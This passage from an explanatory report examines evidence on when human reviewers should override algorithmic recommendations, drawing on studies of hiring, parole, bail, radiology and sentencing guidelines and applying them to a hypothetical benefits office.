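Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into three colours, from green (most promising) to red (least), but managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over an available higher-rated one, and measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed in the job.

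In Angelova and colleagues' summary of the hiring result, managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them from similar pools of applicants should have made hires at least as good as their colleagues'. Among bail judges, by contrast, the override rate did not indicate skill.

This compares managers, not individual overrides, so some exceptions may have been wise even if most weren't. It also doesn't show whether the managers were inconsistent, which would have required the firms to show several managers the same pool of applicants.

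Research on doctors who depart from guidelines is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences between patients couldn't justify most departures from the guidelines. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

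### Parole supervision in Georgia

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion about human judgement. They studied people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers could choose a stricter or milder level.

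The main analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of the cut-offs. Officers overrode the algorithm's recommendation with stricter supervision for 15 percent of them and with milder supervision for 11 percent.

| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Milder supervision | 941 | 63% |

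After adjusting for differences such as criminal history, Assamidanov and Powell found that people who received stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again. Milder supervision made no significant difference in rearrests. They conclude that officers added supervision where it helped and reduced it where it wasn't needed.

Unlike a prediction, an override here changes how the state treats the person. If closer supervision prevents crime, arrests would fall even if officers chose people for it at random. The result for milder supervision is more interesting, because if supervision matters and reducing it did no harm, officers must have picked people who could manage with less. But that argument assumes that closer supervision caused the fall in arrests.

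It may instead reflect whom the officers chose. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people for strict supervision, which would make its true benefit larger than it looks. Their data are less clear. Compared with people for whom officers followed the algorithm, those who received stricter supervision had more past violent offences, but they were also about a year older and had fewer arrests for drugs, property crimes and felonies overall. Officers may have been responding to the seriousness of past crimes in people who were already less likely to be arrested again.

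Random assignment could help separate these explanations. Assamidanov and Powell write that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but their main calculation compares people who received overrides with people who didn't. A stronger test would compare the parolees of officers who often increase supervision with those of officers who rarely do, because chance would have decided which group each person was in. The study is a working paper, and Powell works for the agency that supervises the parolees. Like the other studies, it has only one officer's decision per person, so it can't show how many overrides a second officer would also have made.

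### Testing for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

Angelova and colleagues ask whether judges are more accurate than an algorithm. A reviewer can know something useful and still be no more accurate than the algorithm, if her other mistakes outweigh the benefit of that knowledge. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues (2023) propose a way to look for such knowledge separately from her overall accuracy.

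One test pairs cases that look identical to the algorithm because their recorded facts are the same. An expert who knows only those facts can tell the two cases apart only by luck. The test swaps her two decisions in randomly chosen pairs, counts her mistakes after the swaps, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as her real ones, she probably has information that isn't in the recorded facts.

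Suppose an office finds ten pairs of flagged claims with the same income, household size and past payments. In each pair, a thorough investigation shows that the algorithm flagged one claim correctly and the other wrongly. A reviewer has overridden one flag in each pair, and in nine pairs she overrode the mistaken flag. A guesser would get nine or more right only about 1 percent of the time, so she has probably learned something from the claimants' letters. If she had been right in only six pairs, the result would mean little, because a guesser would do at least that well 38 percent of the time.

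The reviewer could pass this test and still make the office's decisions worse. On these 20 claims, the algorithm makes ten mistakes, one in each pair, and she makes two, both in the pair she got wrong. But if she also overrides 12 correct decisions on other claims, she makes 14 mistakes to the algorithm's ten. Alur and colleagues found something similar in a hospital emergency department. Doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut appeared to use information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were.

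The test and the bail study's comparison may therefore lead to different conclusions about the same person. An office deciding whether to let a reviewer override the algorithm should compare her accuracy with the algorithm's. The test of matched pairs is more useful for finding out whether she has noticed something worth adding to the algorithm.

Exact matches are hard to find when the algorithm uses many facts. An office can match similar claims instead, but then the reviewer may be responding to a small recorded difference rather than to information the algorithm lacks. The office also needs to know the right answer for both claims in a pair, whatever the reviewer decided. Bail records, for example, don't provide this for detained defendants.

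An override can pass the test without being repeatable by other reviewers, because the reviewer who got nine pairs right may be the only person in the office who can interpret those letters.

### Checking the overrides that only one reviewer makes

The studies of bail, child welfare, hiring and parole have outcome data, but each case was decided only once. Many people decided each case in the insurance audit and the Second Circuit experiment, which have no outcome data. Goldberg's study comes closest to having both outcomes and repeated decisions, but his clinicians weren't reviewing an algorithm's recommendations.

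An office could collect both for a sample of its own claims. Suppose it investigates 400 flagged claims thoroughly, and two reviewers decide each one independently, without seeing the investigation's results. At the rates in the worked example, both reviewers would override the decision on 32 claims, only one would override it on 96, and both would confirm it on 272.

The office can check whether inconsistent overrides predict the algorithm's errors by comparing the 96 split claims with the claims that both reviewers confirmed. If the algorithm was wrong about 10 percent of the claims in both groups, an override by just one reviewer doesn't help predict its errors. If it was wrong about 30 percent of the split claims and only 10 percent of the confirmed ones, it is more likely to be wrong when one reviewer overrides it, although most of those overrides are still mistakes.

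## Whether reviewers can be made more consistent without losing information

Suppose an office investigates the 96 claims on which its two reviewers split and finds that the algorithm was wrong on 30 percent of them. Then about 29 of the overrides that only one reviewer made were corrections that the other missed, and the rest were mistakes. Anything that makes the reviewers agree more often will remove some of both, so an office that wants to reduce noise has to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

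### Advice from a machine

In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) measured both. They asked 643 Americans to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments, after practising on ten others. Participants then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. A control group looked at the apartments again one at a time. A second group did the same but also saw a statistical model's estimate of each price.

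The other three groups compared apartments in pairs. One got random pairs. Another got pairs that its members had priced in the opposite order from most people. For example, someone might have priced apartment A at $600,000 and B at $900,000 when most people would think A was worth more. The last group got pairs chosen the same way and was also told which apartment most people would think was worth more.

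The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference from the control group divided by the typical spread among the results. A value of 0.5 counts as medium.

| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Gain in consistency | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (control) | 29% | – | – |
| One at a time, with machine advice | 67% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Random pairs | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
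| Chosen pairs | 39% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chosen pairs, with the majority's view | 43% | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Machine advice had by far the largest effect. It brought people's estimates about $122,000 closer to the group's average and about $105,000 closer to the true price. People who move towards the same number become more consistent even if that number is wrong. Here they also became more accurate because the model predicted prices well, accounting for 86 percent of the variation.

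Poor advice can fail even to make people more consistent. In a pilot on predicting crime, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice that was right only 58 percent of the time. People became more consistent on some cases but less consistent on others, often because wrong advice drew some of them away from the correct answer. Suppose 90 percent of an office's reviewers would decide a case correctly on their own, so two of them would disagree 18 percent of the time. If wrong advice leaves only half of them with the correct answer, two reviewers will disagree 50 percent of the time. If it persuades all of them, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

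The chosen pairs helped people without revealing any prices. The software that chose them had learned from other people's comparisons of apartments and had never seen the true prices. It could predict with 98 percent accuracy which of two apartments most people would think was more expensive, and that apartment was in fact more expensive 88.5 percent of the time. So when people looked again at a pair they had ordered differently from most people, they had usually made a mistake. Telling them the majority's view made no significant difference, perhaps because they could guess it.

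A benefits office could try this by showing a reviewer two claims, one she overrode and one she confirmed, when most of her colleagues would have done the reverse. The office would not need to know who was entitled to payment, and the reviewer would decide for herself whether to change anything. But if most reviewers favour well-written letters, seeing these pairs would encourage her to favour them too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also warn that methods for reducing inconsistency can silence minority views. They tested untrained people on a task of moderate difficulty, and they expect weaker effects on very easy or very hard tasks.

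### Doctors who see an algorithm's diagnosis

Doctors who read scans with the help of software do something closer to reviewing flagged cases. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists look for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones. The radiologists worked alone first and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Average agreement between pairs of radiologists (kappa) rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination, and their accuracy rose from 83.4 to 90.7 percent.

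The tool alone was right only 74.8 percent of the time. It could still help because it tended to miss real fractures, while the radiologists tended to report fractures that weren't there. With the tool, each radiologist marked about 22 fewer false fractures on average but missed about six more real ones, so most of the findings they dropped were wrong. Requiring them to follow the tool would have done harm, because when at least five radiologists had disagreed with it in the first round, they were right 76 times out of 86. No group worked without the tool in both rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

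Other studies have mixed results. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* reports that AI raised agreement among five clinicians from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.61 and made the less experienced ones more accurate. In *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model*, a study of growths near the ovaries, AI raised junior radiologists' accuracy from 65.2 to 82.9 percent and the one expert's from 81.6 to 86.5 percent. The gap in accuracy shrank from 16 points to less than 4.

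*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports that six radiologists reading prostate scans agreed with each other no more when they used AI (kappa 0.573) than when they didn't (0.584). Each radiologist gave almost the same scores both times, so the software can't have removed much noise or useful judgement.

Doctors also differ in how readily they accept advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images. When the AI contradicted a clinician's first diagnosis, professors accepted its advice 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.0 percent for senior residents and 79.7 percent for junior ones. After seeing the advice, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Clinicians who rejected the advice usually did worse than the AI in this test, and were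 right only 32 percent of the time, or 42 percent for professors.

The AI in that study was very accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which some of the advice was deliberately wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Readers who adopted the same wrong suggestion would have agreed with each other.

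### Recommendations that some judges ignore

A recommendation can make decisions less consistent if some people follow it and others don't. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of this in Kentucky, where bail judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. The predictions stayed the same, so the judges learned nothing new about the defendants.

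The share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent. Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges put some of the blame on the state's advice if a defendant committed a crime after release.

The effect was 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, judges had treated Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk about equally. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges. When the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. This relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so the reason for it is uncertain.

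A shared recommendation can therefore create level noise. Suppose every judge in a state spares 30 percent of defendants from money bail. After a new recommendation, half of the judges start sparing 50 percent and the other half change nothing. The level variance rises from zero to 0.01, the same as in the worked example of reviewers who override 10 or 30 percent of cases.

Advice can also make reviewers' decisions more similar. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a study of five medical centres in which a decision-support tool cut CT use by 6 to 10 percent among doctors who ordered many scans and raised it slightly among those who ordered few. Another trial it cites found no significant effect. More similar ordering rates don't show that the scans doctors stopped ordering were unnecessary.

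Some departures from algorithmic advice are consistent across judges, and reducing noise would not remove them. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when sentences would depart from an algorithm's advice. If judges share a tendency to sentence Black offenders more harshly, making their sentences more alike will preserve it.

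### Binding rules

Judges can't simply ignore a binding rule. In 1984 the US Congress set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines for the federal courts. The guidelines took effect in 1987 and assigned each offender a sentencing range in months, based mainly on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. Judges needed a recognised reason to sentence outside that range.

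The guidelines seem to have reduced the differences between judges, though by less than their supporters might have hoped. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated in 1999 that the average sentences of two typical judges with comparable cases differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, just before the guidelines, and by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993.

In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. In a 2014 study of almost 400,000 defendants, Crystal Yang reported that the differences between judges had doubled since the ruling. Judges appointed before the ruling stayed closer to the guidelines than those appointed after it, which suggests that years of working under binding guidelines had shaped their habits.

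Both studies compared judges' average sentences, so they measured mainly level noise. Most of the disagreement among judges in the Second Circuit experiment was pattern noise. The guidelines may have reduced that too, since they fixed how much an offender's record should count, but averages can't confirm it. No one can calculate how much useful judgement the guidelines removed, because there is no correct sentence to compare with the actual ones. Some of the discretion may also have passed to prosecutors, whose choice of charge helps determine the sentencing range.

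When people follow a rule, they also follow its mistakes. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended by guidelines. Errors in both directions affected the sentences that judges imposed.

A benefits office can write rules that preserve what its reviewers know. In the office where accountants catch ten income errors and nurses catch ten medical ones, a checklist could tell everyone how to look for both kinds, and if it worked perfectly, every reviewer would catch all 20. A ban on overrides would make the reviewers just as consistent, but they would catch none. To write the checklist, somebody has to work out and write down what each profession notices, and it is easier to explain how to spot a misrecorded payslip than what makes a letter unconvincing.

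### Several reviewers for each case

An office can also leave its reviewers as they are and combine their decisions. If *k* randomly chosen reviewers decide a case independently, the average of their answers keeps all of the shared signal, while the variance of the noise falls to one part in *k*. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of that average, where *r* is the reliability of one reviewer:

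reliability of *k* reviewers = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With a reliability of 0.25, three reviewers reach 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.50 and nine reach 2.25 / 3 = 0.75.

| Reviewers per claim | Reliability | Limit on the correlation with correct answers | Reviews for 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 300 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 900 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2,700 |

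The formula applies to the share of reviewers who override, and the office still has to turn that share into a decision, most obviously by majority vote. In the worked example, 60 percent of reviewers override in a contentious fifth of cases and 10 percent override in the rest. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in all the contentious cases and right in the rest. A single reviewer then makes 16 mistakes in 100 cases on average, while a majority vote among three reviewers gives about 9 and a majority vote among nine gives about 5.

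Each extra review prevents fewer mistakes as more reviewers are added. For 100 claims, moving from one reviewer to three takes 200 extra reviews and prevents about 7 mistakes, or one for every 30 reviews. Moving from three to nine takes another 600 reviews and prevents about 4 more mistakes, or one for every 155. The office can get the same results as a three-reviewer vote with 224 reviews instead of 300 by asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree.

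The vote helps in this example because most reviewers are right. If the algorithm was right about the contentious claims and 60 percent of reviewers were swayed by well-written letters, a majority vote among three reviewers would wrongly override 65 percent of those claims, and a vote among nine would wrongly override 73 percent.

People who share mistakes also gain less from voting. If three people are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 78 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 percent when they all make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who had AI help during training became more accurate individually, but they made more errors in common than those who had help only while doing the task. An office that trains all its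 reviewers on the same algorithm's answers might therefore gain less from having three of them vote on a case.

A majority vote can also overrule the best reviewer. Suppose one reviewer is always right and her two colleagues each override a fifth of cases at random. When she correctly overrides a decision, at least one of them will agree only 36 percent of the time, so the office would lose almost two-thirds of her corrections. Letting the group choose whom to believe may not solve this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, notes that people who receive several opinions like to select among them but rarely do better than a simple average.

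### Using a second reviewer to break ties with the algorithm

The AI can take the place of one of the voters. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method in *Beyond AI advice* in which a person decides a case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrests. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

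The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. The new method did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the wrong advice kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time.

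Overall, the method was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, the method would improve accuracy wherever the AI was right in more than about 53 percent of cases. In these data, the AI was right in 77 percent. But an office employs reviewers mainly to catch the algorithm's errors, and the method loses useful judgement in those cases.

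A benefits office would also have to mix unflagged claims into its queue, as in the second arm of an audit, so that reviewers couldn't guess the algorithm's recommendation.

### Who should be able to override

Someone who regards inconsistency as error will want to restrict overrides. If wrongly stopping a payment is as bad as wrongly continuing one, restricting overrides makes decisions more accurate only when fewer than half of the overrides are right. Suppose again that 20 of 100 flags are wrong and that reviewers override 20. At a reliability of 0.25, they could at best make 12 correct overrides and 8 mistaken ones, leaving the office with 16 mistakes. Confirming every flag would leave it with 20, so in this case a ban on overrides would add 4 mistakes. If the reviewers override at random, they make 4 correct overrides and 16 mistaken ones, leaving 32 mistakes, and a ban would prevent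 12 of them.

A noise audit can sometimes settle whether overrides are worth having without outcome data. With these override and error rates, reviewers whose reliability is below about 0.14 can't be right in more than half of their overrides. The share that must be right depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly stopping a claimant's payment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, overrides are worth having as long as one in four is right.

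Anyone who thinks reviewers differ for good reasons will want to protect their discretion. The office could still clarify its definitions and show reviewers pairs of claims they have ranked in an unusual order. These measures leave every decision to the reviewer, but they probably remove less noise than machine advice. In the apartment experiment, showing participants selected pairs improved consistency by 0.15, while machine advice improved it by 0.70. Claimants' outcomes would still depend heavily on which reviewer they got. This policy makes most sense for questions such as hardship, where the rules allow more than one answer and no investigation could show whose overrides were better.

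If agreement sets only an upper limit on information, the office has to find out whose overrides are right. A tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, and a ban on overrides would have wasted their skill. The office could let a reviewer's overrides stand if investigations had usually supported that reviewer's earlier ones, and send other reviewers' overrides to a second person. Every reviewer would keep the power to override, which Article 14 requires, and new reviewers would have time to improve, as Norris found refugee judges did.

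Identifying the good reviewers requires many investigations. If the office investigates 100 of a reviewer's overrides and finds that 60 were right, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so her true rate could be as low as about 50 percent. A reviewer who overrides 20 percent of claims needs 500 flagged claims to produce 100 overrides. The office would also have to investigate some of her confirmations, because otherwise a reviewer could earn a good record by overriding only the most obvious errors.

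Skilled reviewers may be most useful for settling disagreements. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. Their method was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice when a member of the top group broke the ties, and the gain was largest for the weakest first reviewers. It was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when a member of the bottom group broke them. These differences are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers appear to have ranked people on the same decisions they used to test the method, so lucky guesses counted twice. An office should rank its reviewers on one set of investigated claims and check the ranking on another before giving anyone the deciding vote.
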